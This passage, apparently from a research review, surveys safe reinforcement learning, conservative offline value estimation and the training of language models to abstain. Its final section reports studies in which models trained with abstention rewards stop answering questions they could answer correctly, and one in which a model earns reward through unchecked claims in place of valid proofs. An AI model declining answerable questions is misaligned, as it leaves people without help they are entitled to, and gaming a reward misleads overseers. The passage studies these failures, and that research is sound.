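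These experiments measured failures and reward, not the accuracy of the critic's estimates of risk. If those estimates are too high by design, they cannot be calibrated, although they might still rank actions well. The agent also sees outcomes only for the actions the critic allows, so when the critic rejects an action that would have worked, the agent can correct the estimate only by learning from similar actions.

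Some early failures are unavoidable for an agent that starts without knowing any safe action. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, analyse such an agent, which treats every action as safe until its data show otherwise. Its total violation, the sum of how far it exceeds the safety limit at each step, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. But if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total stops growing with time.

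### Exploring when mistakes are not allowed

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, gave the agent a separate safety policy that takes over when the agent is in danger. They first trained this policy in simulation, where it could fail freely and start from any state. Then they froze the safety policy and had the agent learn to reach target positions.

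One study tested a method that switches control between a safety policy and another policy. It used two simulated tasks in which an agent fails if it does nothing: balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a drone. At each step, critics estimate how long the safety policy would need to return the agent to a stable state in the worst 10% of cases. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps and gives back control once the other policy's next action would keep the estimate below 30.

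The cart made at most 27 mistakes in a training run of 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most seven in a million steps. Some runs had no mistakes. But the cart reached only about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for an agent trained without the safety policy. The researchers explain that the safety policy kept the cart away from some targets close to the end of the track. The unconstrained agent reached nearly all the targets, so most of the shortfall came from caution rather than the cart's physical limits.

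When the safety policy's thresholds for taking over and giving back control were both 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few targets. With both thresholds at 70 steps, it reached more targets but made far more mistakes.

In every cart episode that ended in a mistake, the safety policy was already in control, so the switch to it had come too late. Typically, the critics' estimates disagreed strongly just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had practised little in such situations. The number of mistakes depended heavily on this earlier training. With one safety policy the cart made no mistakes in three runs, while the worst policy led to more than 25.

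These failures came from poor self-knowledge, because the switch relied on an estimate of what the safety policy could do, and that estimate was wrong where the policy had too little training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that a trusted safety policy is not enough without "a clear understanding of its limitations". They suggest treating disagreement between the critics as a warning and continuing to train the safety policy while the agent explores.

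### Recent methods with few or no violations

The strongest recent results come from safe learning on real hardware. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. Their algorithm keeps several models of how the car might respond and accepts a driving policy only if its predicted safety penalty stays within a limit under every model. If the limit is 10 and three models predict penalties of 4, 6 and 11, the algorithm rejects the policy, even though the average prediction is 7.

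The algorithm started with a set of recorded drives. A budget limited the expected energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch the tyres and still count as safe. In three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the budget throughout, whereas a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

This algorithm also guarantees something close to self-knowledge. Each new policy must visit situations where the models are uncertain, and the algorithm stops when no safe policy would be informative enough. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent can by then accurately predict the reward and cost of every policy in its safe set. The proof applies to Gaussian process models, but the race car's models were neural networks, and the experiments report rewards and costs but not the accuracy of such predictions.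 The guarantee also doesn't cover safe policies that the agent can't reach through a continuous series of other safe policies, such as a running leap when only slow steps are known to be safe.

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how far a safe zone can grow. Their algorithm finds the largest zone that is safe under every outcome its model still allows. It then uses data from inside the zone to rule out some of those outcomes, which may make the zone larger. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. On classic control tasks, this took only a few rounds, with no safety violations.

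Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone can't grow beyond this point unless data from inside it reduce uncertainty outside it. Such a reduction requires some continuity in how the world behaves. The final zone may therefore be smaller than the true one.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps an agent within its constraints with high probability throughout training, provided it starts with a safe policy. If it starts with an unsafe one, its violations fall to the same level. The researchers trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. Some of the theory's assumptions did not hold in these experiments.

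### Robots that can afford to fall

Designers can reduce the loss from each failure instead of preventing failures. The jumping robot never jumped when a fall lost nine times what a crossing gained. If a fall loses no more than a crossing gains, the same robot jumps immediately and starts to learn.

Failures can also help an agent learn the task itself. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, simulated a running robot that earned a reward for each hop. With a badly chosen initial policy, the robot falls at once from any viable state, meaning any state from which a fall is avoidable. Small changes to the policy don't affect the reward, so the robot can't learn from them. If it starts in a state from which a fall is unavoidable, the same policy may produce another hop before the robot falls, and the reward then reflects which changes help.

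Adding starting states from which the hopping robot was bound to fail enlarged the range of policies from which it could learn by 79%. Nearly doubling the random variation in its leg angle, from 8 to 15 degrees, enlarged that range by only 13%. Across 50 random initial policies, 60% more trials succeeded when training included the doomed states. The experiment measured how well the robot hopped rather than what it knew about its limits, but it shows that keeping a learner out of such states can leave it less capable.

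Heim and Spröwitz concluded that engineers should build robots that are sturdy and can stumble for several steps before they fall. Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, trained a controller for the fall itself. They penalised hard impacts in simulation, with the largest penalties for blows to the head, and rewarded the robot for ending in a chosen pose. The resulting falls were softer than those of a robot that went limp or froze its joints. In a separate test, a controller trained to protect a battery on the robot's back cut the force of the worst impacts on it from about 3,300 newtons to 800. (These figures are 95th percentiles.)

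The researchers then used a stick to push over a real two-legged robot that weighed 16 kilograms and stood 84 centimetres tall. It fell into ten different poses without noticeable damage. This is encouraging, but the test was much less demanding than the precise search for a limit described earlier, which took more than 300 failures. The controller also doesn't determine when the robot should fall. A robot that used it during jumps would need another system to detect that a jump had gone wrong, and that system would need an accurate estimate of what the robot can still recover from.

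### Simulated failures

Failures in a simulator have almost no consequences. Strauch and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once for about two days on a single graphics card. But simulators can be least reliable when a robot fails. Their simulator sometimes produced excessively large contact forces, so they capped these at 10,000 newtons during training. They also added noise to the sensor readings and gave the robots small random pushes, so that the controller would not depend on details the simulator gets wrong.

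An agent that learns its limits in a simulator learns the limits of the simulated body. It will be overconfident if the real motors are weaker, and may never try some jumps it could make if they are stronger. In their study of the running robot, Heim and colleagues used a simulator in which the robot's spring was 20% too soft. They used it to estimate how quickly safety changes between similar actions, but did not rely on it for the position of the boundary. They centred the starting estimate on a gait already known to work, and the robot then found the boundary through further trials. In this experiment, the "real" robot was also a simulation.

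Simulated failures also help only if the simulation covers the right situations. The cart's safety policy trained for two million steps and could start from any state, but its mistakes still seemed to come from situations it had rarely encountered.

### Failures inferred from safe demonstrations

An agent can sometimes learn which behaviour is unsafe without anyone having to try it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that an expert always takes the most efficient safe route, so any more efficient route that was physically possible must break some rule. The algorithm generates such routes and treats them as examples of unsafe behaviour.

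In one example, any combination of squares on a five-by-five grid might be forbidden, which gives about 34 million possibilities. The researchers counted how many remained after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Possibilities left using safe routes only | Possibilities left with inferred unsafe routes added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

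No further demonstration could distinguish between the last three possibilities, because no task has a better route that passes through just one of the two squares still in doubt. More generally, Chou and colleagues prove that the method can identify only an outer layer of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the agent can move in one step. When the agent minimises only distance, a straight path gives no information about the squares beside it, since no shorter path exists.

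The inference is also weaker when the expert is imperfect. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, the researchers treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the driver's route. This experiment had the largest errors in the paper.

The method needs a model of how the robot moves and what its controls can do before it can work out which more efficient routes were possible. It can therefore learn where the danger is, but the robot's abilities are built into the model from the start. If the model wrongly implies that the robot could have jumped a gap, the method will infer from an expert's detour that the gap is forbidden, when the jump is actually too long.

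## Experiments with pessimistic learning from recorded data

A hospital might use offline reinforcement learning to train a treatment policy on old case notes, or a company might use it to train a robot on logs from human-operated machines. Because the agent learns only from recorded data, it can't do damage while it learns, but it also can't check its estimates by acting.

### Why untested actions look too good

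Most of these methods estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. To estimate the value of a recorded action, the agent adds the reward that followed it to an estimate of the next state's value. The next state's value depends on what the agent would do there, which may be an action that is not in the recorded data.

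Suppose a robot could take any of four untested actions in a given state, each with a true value of 0.5, and its neural network estimates them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. These estimates are right on average, but the robot would choose the action with the highest estimate, so it values the state at 0.9. This raises its estimate for every recorded action that leads to that state. A robot learning by trial and error would take the overrated action, get about 0.5 and correct its estimate. An offline learner can't make that correction, so its policy tends to favour the actions it overrates most.

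### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty that pushes these estimates down. (*Q* is the usual symbol for the value of an action.) Let *A* be the average estimated value of the actions the agent's policy would choose in the recorded states, *B* the average estimated value of the actions in the record, and *E* the mean squared error of ordinary value learning. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, looks for the values that minimise

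*α(A − B) + E/2*.

The number *α* sets how strong the penalty is. Training lowers the estimates for actions that are likely under the policy and raises them for actions in the record. If an action is equally likely under the policy and in the record, the two effects cancel out.

For a one-step problem with plenty of data, the estimate for each action is its true value minus *α(π/β − 1)*, where *π* is how often the policy chooses the action and *β* is how often it appears in the record. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and a robot's policy leaps a gap half the time and takes a detour otherwise, but operators leapt in only 5% of recorded cases. The estimate is 0.9 too low for the leap, about 0.05 too high for the detour, and about 0.43 too low for the policy as a whole.

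Kumar and colleagues prove that, if *α* is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very probably no higher than its true value in any recorded state. This guarantee applies to the average over the policy's choices, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it is for the detour. The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the record. They leave a full analysis of deep neural networks to future work.

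The penalty worked well in experiments, where CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. On three sets of data from a simulated hopping robot, its estimates of the policy's value were 7 to 43 points too low. A common alternative, which takes the lowest estimate from 20 networks, gave values about 2,500 to 885,000 points too high.

But a lower bound can be far below the true value. For example, an agent that valued everything at minus one million would also satisfy the guarantee.

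### A bad action and an untested one

An agent can have a low estimate for an action because the action is bad or because nobody has tried it. The table illustrates this with a simpler penalty that shrinks as the number of recorded attempts grows. A robot at a 0.8-metre gap earns 1 for jumping across and loses 1 for falling, while a detour earns 0.3 on average. For each action, the robot takes the average recorded reward, or zero if there are no records, and subtracts 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded attempts (or 1 if there are none). In the last column, the robot adds this amount instead.

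| Action | Recorded attempts | Average reward | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Standing jump | 100 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Running leap | 0 | Unknown (set to 0) | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The standing jump and the running leap have the same pessimistic value. The robot has good evidence against the standing jump, which failed 95 times out of 100, but no evidence about the running leap. If it stores only the pessimistic values, it can't tell these two cases apart.

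The loss matters if the robot will get a chance to practise, or if somebody wants to know whether it can make the leap. The optimistic values, if the robot had stored them too, would show that the leap might beat the detour and that the standing jump almost certainly won't. If the robot has to act now and will never learn more, the loss makes no difference, because a cautious robot would take the detour either way.

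### What a cautious record leaves out

A robot's successes at narrow gaps, whether live or recorded, don't show how much wider a gap it could cross. If operators never sent the robot across wide gaps, no algorithm can learn from their record alone what would have happened there. Researchers call this a data coverage problem, and the agent can overcome it only with outside information or an assumption such as a Lipschitz constant.

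Even when the record includes some aggressive actions, a pessimistic learner may make little use of them. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cautious rule with an average reward of 16 produced 97% of a log, and the other 3% consisted of more aggressive actions. An agent that imitates the log earns about 16. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) earns only about 17, because it lowers its value estimates for the aggressive actions, which have little support in the log. This is a mistake if those actions were really better, but not if they were artefacts of an old controller.

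### Adding failures to the record

The robot in the table could rule out the standing jump because the record included 95 falls. This suggests that engineers should include failures in the data. Kumar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing benchmark results from records of expert behaviour with results from records that mix expert and random behaviour. In the table below, random behaviour scores about 0 and expert behaviour about 100.

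| Simulated robot | CQL, expert data | CQL, mixed data | Imitation, expert data | Imitation, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 104.8 | 92.5 | 107.0 | 1.3 |
| Hopper | 109.9 | 110.5 | 109.0 | 10.1 |
| Walker | 153.9 | 91.1 | 125.7 | 0.7 |

The imitator failed on mixed data because it copied the bad behaviour along with the good. CQL could use the rewards to tell them apart, so it still did well, but the random data didn't improve its scores. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance on the half-cheetah and the walker fell as the share of random data rose. Some of that fall may be due to the smaller share of expert data.

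These experiments measured reward, so they don't show whether the agents became better at predicting their own failures. Near misses at the edge of an agent's ability would also reveal much more about its limit than random movements do. When such failures are too dangerous to collect, an agent can sometimes infer what would fail from safe demonstrations, as in the experiments on learning constraints.

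### Losing a skill when live learning begins

Engineers often train an agent offline and then fine-tune it by letting it learn from live experience. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that agents trained with CQL, which makes pessimistic value estimates, often got worse during fine-tuning before they improved. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up and place an object despite a distractor. The CQL agent reached about half the maximum score offline, then lost much of this skill when live training began. It recovered as its value estimates rose to a realistic level.

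They argue that this happens because mediocre new actions can look excellent next to estimates that are far too low. Suppose a robot has learned a jump worth 0.8 but values it at only 0.1. During live training it tries a clumsy hop worth 0.3 and learns from the result to value the hop at about 0.3, three times its estimate for the jump. The algorithm then changes the policy to hop more and jump less.

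In the earlier models, agents that underestimated an action avoided it and never found out how good it was. This robot underestimates an action it already does well, so it switches to a worse one. It can correct the error because it keeps acting and can discover that its hops earn less than its jumps did. But relearning the jump takes many more attempts, some of which may end in falls.

Cal-QL prevents this by limiting how far the penalty can lower an estimate. The limit is a reference value, usually the average reward that the recorded behaviour went on to earn from the same state. When calculating *A* in the CQL formula, the algorithm replaces any estimate below the reference value with the reference value, so the penalty stops lowering that estimate. If the recorded behaviour was worth 0.5, the jump's estimate stays at about 0.5 or above, and a hop worth 0.3 no longer looks better. A new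 action worth 0.6 could still look better than the jump, even though the jump is really worth 0.8.

Nakamoto and colleagues call estimates above this floor "calibrated". This is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because the estimates can still be well below the true values.

They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, including walking through mazes, operating kitchen appliances and handling objects with a robotic hand. Scores in the table are out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during live training, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

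| Method | Score before live training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, with the penalty removed for live training | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL, another offline method | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the 11 tasks. It differed most from CQL on a task in which a robotic hand had to turn a pen, where CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Removing the penalty at the start of live training made the average result worse.

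The benefit depended on data coverage. In one maze experiment, the record contained only trips from one starting point to one goal. CQL's estimates were much too low, and its performance dropped when live training began and did not recover. With a more varied record of the same maze, which also gave the agent a wider choice of actions, CQL's estimates were already on about the right scale, and it did as well as Cal-QL.

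### What later experiments changed

More recent work has qualified both the remedy and the explanation. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning should preserve either the policy from offline training or the behaviour in the recorded data, whichever performs better. They compared two groups of methods in 63 settings. They correctly predicted which group would do better in 45 settings, and the result was the opposite of their prediction in only three.

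Of two newer methods, WSRL keeps the trained policy and discards the recorded data, while RLPD keeps the data but starts with an untrained policy. WSRL did much better in a large maze, and RLPD did much better at moving a ball with a robotic hand.

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that no longer have access to the recorded data during live training. Cal-QL's correction reduced the early collapse in two maze tasks, but not consistently across tasks or settings. Slowing down changes in the value estimates did not prevent the collapse, and measures based on these estimates didn't reliably predict it. Low estimates are therefore probably not the whole explanation. However, this was a harder test than Cal-QL's original one, because Cal-QL normally continues to train on the recorded data alongside the new data, and *ANCHOR* found that removing the recorded data often causes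 a sharp drop by itself.

Their own method at first keeps the policy close to the one from offline training, then gradually removes this restriction, keeping only a small penalty on the values. It had the best average final score across six tasks. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a second value function and trains it in a separate phase before fine-tuning begins.

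Cho and colleagues also found that, on all four tasks they examined, agents trained without CQL's penalty during live training ended up doing as well as or better than agents that kept it. This seems to conflict with the poor result in the table above. One possible reason is that the agents in the earlier experiment were still training on the old record, where only the penalty stopped them from overrating untested actions.

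### Values at a chosen level of confidence

An agent can also set its level of caution after training. In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) trained a network that estimates a separate value for each level of confidence. The estimate at 90% confidence should be low enough that the true value has a 90% chance of being at least as high, while the estimate at 50% confidence can be higher. During use, the agent chooses the level whose values best fit the rewards it has received so far.

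In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid that contained lava. Its moves went astray 30% of the time in the training data but only 15% in the test, so a risky short route had become the better choice. CQL with a strong penalty stayed on the long route. The new agent became less cautious over ten attempts and learned to take the short route.

The average improvement on 17 Atari video games was smaller. On data sampled from a learner's play throughout its training, the method scored 110.1 and CQL scored 105.7. On data from the learner's early, weaker play, they scored 77.8 and 65.8, respectively.

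For live training, Hong and colleagues also learn an upper bound on each value. The agent chooses the action with the highest upper bound, as long as its lower bound is not too far below the highest lower bound available. This method had the best final score on four of the five games they tried. CQL often improved least, for example from 111 to 119 on Q\*bert, where the new method improved from 111 to 140.

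This rule would not make the robot in the earlier example try its running leap, because the leap's lower bound of −1.0 is too far below the detour's 0.2. It encourages the agent to explore actions that already have some evidence in their favour. Hong and colleagues also had trouble measuring how much evidence there was, because their networks could not reliably distinguish recorded from unrecorded actions in the same state. They therefore based the strength of the penalty on how often the state appeared in the record.

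### Policies that adapt to what they find

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that keeps several hypotheses about the world and changes its behaviour as it learns which one fits. In one example, a driving agent has many records of trips on main roads and only a few on a side street that might be faster. A pessimistic agent always takes the main road, while an adaptive agent can try the side street and turn back if it meets heavy traffic.

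They prove that in some problems even the best fixed policy, however pessimistic, does far worse than an adaptive one. For example, an agent in a room with four doors has to identify the unlocked one from a picture. If the agent misreads the picture, a fixed policy keeps pushing the same locked door, whereas an adaptive policy tries another.

Their algorithm trains several value functions and gives more weight to those that best predict what happens. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version. After training on 1,000, it solved 79%, compared with 75%. The improvement on standard benchmarks was relatively small. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the recorded data, which didn't suggest several distinct strategies. They would also expect no improvement in the driving example if the record contained no trips on side streets.

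An agent may still explore an option missing from the recorded data if its initial assumptions allow that the option could be good. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) showed this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The data covered only one machine, which paid out half the time. An ensemble of models made similar predictions about that machine, but their predictions about the other varied widely. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always chose the known machine. Without the penalty, it tried the unknown one and then settled on whichever was better.

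Suppose such an agent tries the unknown machine ten times in 100 rounds. If that machine pays out 10% of the time, the agent gives up an average of four points. If it pays out 90% of the time, the agent gains about 40. Experimenting is much less attractive for a robot that could break a leg the first time it fails a jump.

On 33 larger datasets, mostly from simulated robots, the same approach had mixed results. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and five of the seven with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with reasonably good behaviour and narrow coverage. Adding a strong penalty for uncertainty cut its average score on one group of walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 57.4, while a mild penalty left it almost unchanged at 80.4.

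Some of the same researchers have since argued for changing the purpose of offline training. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) say that if an agent will keep learning, it should treat untested actions as uncertain rather than bad, and keep some chance of trying them. They accept that moderate caution may still be necessary, since overestimation returns when the penalties are removed. They point out that benchmarks rarely test whether an offline policy can improve with later experience, and propose scoring agents over several episodes, using records in which the best actions are rare or missing.

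## Experiments that train language models to decline questions

Unlike an agent that learns from a fixed record, a language model in training can attempt every question, because the developer usually has an answer key. But many developers want the model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong. A common way to teach this is to let the model decline questions during training, which leaves no answer to grade. In several 2026 experiments, models trained this way stopped answering questions they could have answered correctly.

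### A scoring rule that discourages guessing

Language models often make up a plausible answer when they lack the right one. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers encourage this by marking answers only as right or wrong, so that a guess might earn a point but "I don't know" never does. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the most widely used tests of language models give no credit for declining.

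The proposed remedy is to penalise errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *λ* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the jumping robot's choice again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of *λ*. A rational agent would therefore answer only if its chance of being right, *p*, meets this condition:

*p > λ/(1 + λ)*.

If *λ* is 4.5, for example, the chance must be above 82%. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. The rule gives a model a reason to decline, but the model still has to estimate *p*.

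### How training overshoots

In the usual training method, the model writes several responses to a question and a program scores them. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. The table shows the effect on "I don't know" in groups of eight responses when *λ* is 1.

| Responses in the group | Average score | Effect on "I don't know" |
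|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.5 | Less likely |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.75 | More likely |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | No change |

An abstention always scores better than a wrong answer, so any group that contains only errors and abstentions reinforces abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the groups that two models produced and found that most of those mixing abstentions with answers had no correct answer. Early training therefore mostly taught the models to abstain. The same parameters handle every question, so this habit can spread to questions that a model could have answered.

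When the model declines a question in all eight of its responses, the responses get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. With the smallest of the three batch sizes they tried, the model soon declined every question and stopped learning.

### What the fixed rule cost, and KARL's alternative

Gao and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 19,200 items from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google. They compared the fixed rule (*λ* = 1) with a binary reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. KARL is their own method. The figures are percentages of test questions.

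| Training | Qwen: correct | Qwen: declined | Qwen: wrong | Llama: correct | Llama: declined | Llama: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Binary reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Fixed rule | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The fixed rule halved Qwen's correct answers, although the same model learned to get 37% right with the binary reward. But the rule also removed nearly nine tenths of Qwen's errors. Under the rule's own scoring, Qwen earned 6.8 points per hundred questions when trained with the rule and only 2.1 when trained with KARL. KARL is better for Qwen only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about three quarters of the reward for a correct one. For Llama, KARL scored higher, 26.0 against 23.4.

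KARL sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If at least one response in the group of responses to a question is correct, it treats the question as within the model's knowledge, rewards correct answers and penalises both errors and abstentions. If none is correct, it rewards abstaining and penalises errors.

In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use the binary reward, under which errors and abstentions both score 0, so a group without a correct answer does not change the model. The model can therefore improve its answers before training strongly favours abstaining. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, so that the model learns to decline the questions it still gets wrong.

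Both halves of the first stage were necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only KARL's reward, Llama's correct answers fell to 36.0%. With only the binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. A model can get stuck answering or abstaining if it stops sampling the other response.

However, one correct response is a lenient test of knowledge. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test with 16 responses per question. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, that question would pass the test 81% of the time, and the model would then lose points for declining a question it usually gets wrong. This may be one reason why KARL's version of Qwen still made so many errors.

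### Why the pull towards the original model fails

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which ought to prevent a collapse into silence. Che and colleagues worked out why it may not. Suppose a number *v* sets the model's probability of answering, *P*, so that *P* rises from 0 to 1 as *v* increases. If the original value was *v₀*, each training step changes *v* in proportion to

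*P(1 − P)[m − β(v − v₀)]*.

Here *m* is the expected score from answering and *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The factor *P(1 − P)* multiplies both the reward term and the penalty term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once a model almost never answers, the reward therefore has little effect on it, and so does the penalty meant to restore its original behaviour. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control theory, where a cautious controller acts too weakly to learn.

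This is harmful mainly because all questions share a single *v*. If each had its own, *v* would rise wherever answering earns a positive score on average. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With *λ* = 4.5, answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, or −1.475 overall. The shared *v* therefore falls, and the model stops answering the easy questions too. Its average score rises from −1.475 to 0, so its training curve shows improvement, even though answering only the easy questions would have earned 0.225.

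In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share the parameters that control answering, and those parameters have only a limited ability to separate easy questions from hard ones.
- The model can abstain during training.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, with *λ* = 1, a model that answers every question in the same mixture scores 0.1 on average, so the first condition fails.

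### Silence within ten steps

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They mixed easy and hard trivia questions so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be either a marker for answering or one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. Yet whenever they forced the model to answer these questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

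A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the silence. In the silent model at the end of training, the push from the reward was zero and the pull back towards the original model was almost zero.

They trained the larger model only once, and it also stopped answering within ten steps. After about 6,000 steps it recovered, and its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many of them. A collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would continue a run for thousands of steps to see whether the model starts answering again.

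Many developers also divide each response's score, after subtracting the group average, by the group's standard deviation, which creates a different problem. If only one of eight responses is an answer, that answer scores +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, whatever *λ* is. A developer who sets *λ* to 4.5 wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but a model that rarely answers then learns to answer whenever that chance is above 50%.

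### When moderate rewards work

Models trained to abstain do not always end up declining every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, taking away 1 for a wrong one and varying the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above *(1 + r)/2*. Before training, with no option to decline, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

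| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of success needed to answer | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards can reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The best support is Qwen's result with a reward of 0.3. Training reduced its errors from 27.3% to 10.3% and its correct answers from 65.4% to 48.0%, compared with the untrained model that had the option to decline. With a reward of 0, training lowered Qwen's correct answers by almost ten percentage points and hardly changed its errors. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

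The table also fits the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. Granite declined most questions only where its average accuracy was below the required chance, and Qwen's accuracy was above it in every row. Huang and colleagues also found no collapse when they used the fixed rule with *λ* = 1 on mathematics and common-sense questions. Their models still answered 85% to 99% of the questions, and had answered about half or more correctly before abstention training.

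In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the same condition on school mathematics problems. Their model got 70.1% right when it answered, so answering everything breaks even when *λ* is about 2.3. The model ended up declining at least 97% of problems when *λ* was roughly four times that value, but it kept answering when *λ* was about 2.9, even though its average answer lost points at the start.

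They describe such cases as a race. Penalties make attempts rarer, but practice makes the remaining attempts better, and the model keeps trying if its success rate passes the threshold before the attempts run out. This suggests starting with generous rewards and making them stricter later. They tested this on a logic task in which the model could either make an unchecked claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt a proof that was rewarded only if valid. After a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs, the model chose the honest option in at least 67% of the relevant cases. Without that phase, it did so in between 4% and 15% of them under the same strict reward.

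Whether refusing earns more than answering depends on the model's ability at the time, which may be much lower than its ability after training. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A refusal earned 0.05 points, so answering was the better choice whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right. The model still refused 99.9% of the time. Without any reward for refusing, the same training produced a model that answered 49% of questions correctly. Refusing is much easier to learn than a search with several steps, and the model probably learned it first.

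When Zhang and colleagues first taught the model to search by having it imitate a stronger model, even a refusal reward of 0.8 did not cause a collapse. At that reward, the model refused 44% of questions and got 43% right. Their remedy sets a separate refusal reward for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the model got it right, and lowers the reward if refusals become too common. With the best setting they found, the model refused 19% of questions and its accuracy fell only from 55% to 53%, while the share of its answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%.

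### Answering in training, abstaining later

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, *c*, from 0 to 1. Developers choose a confidence threshold only when they deploy the model, and the system then withholds any answer with a *c* below that threshold.

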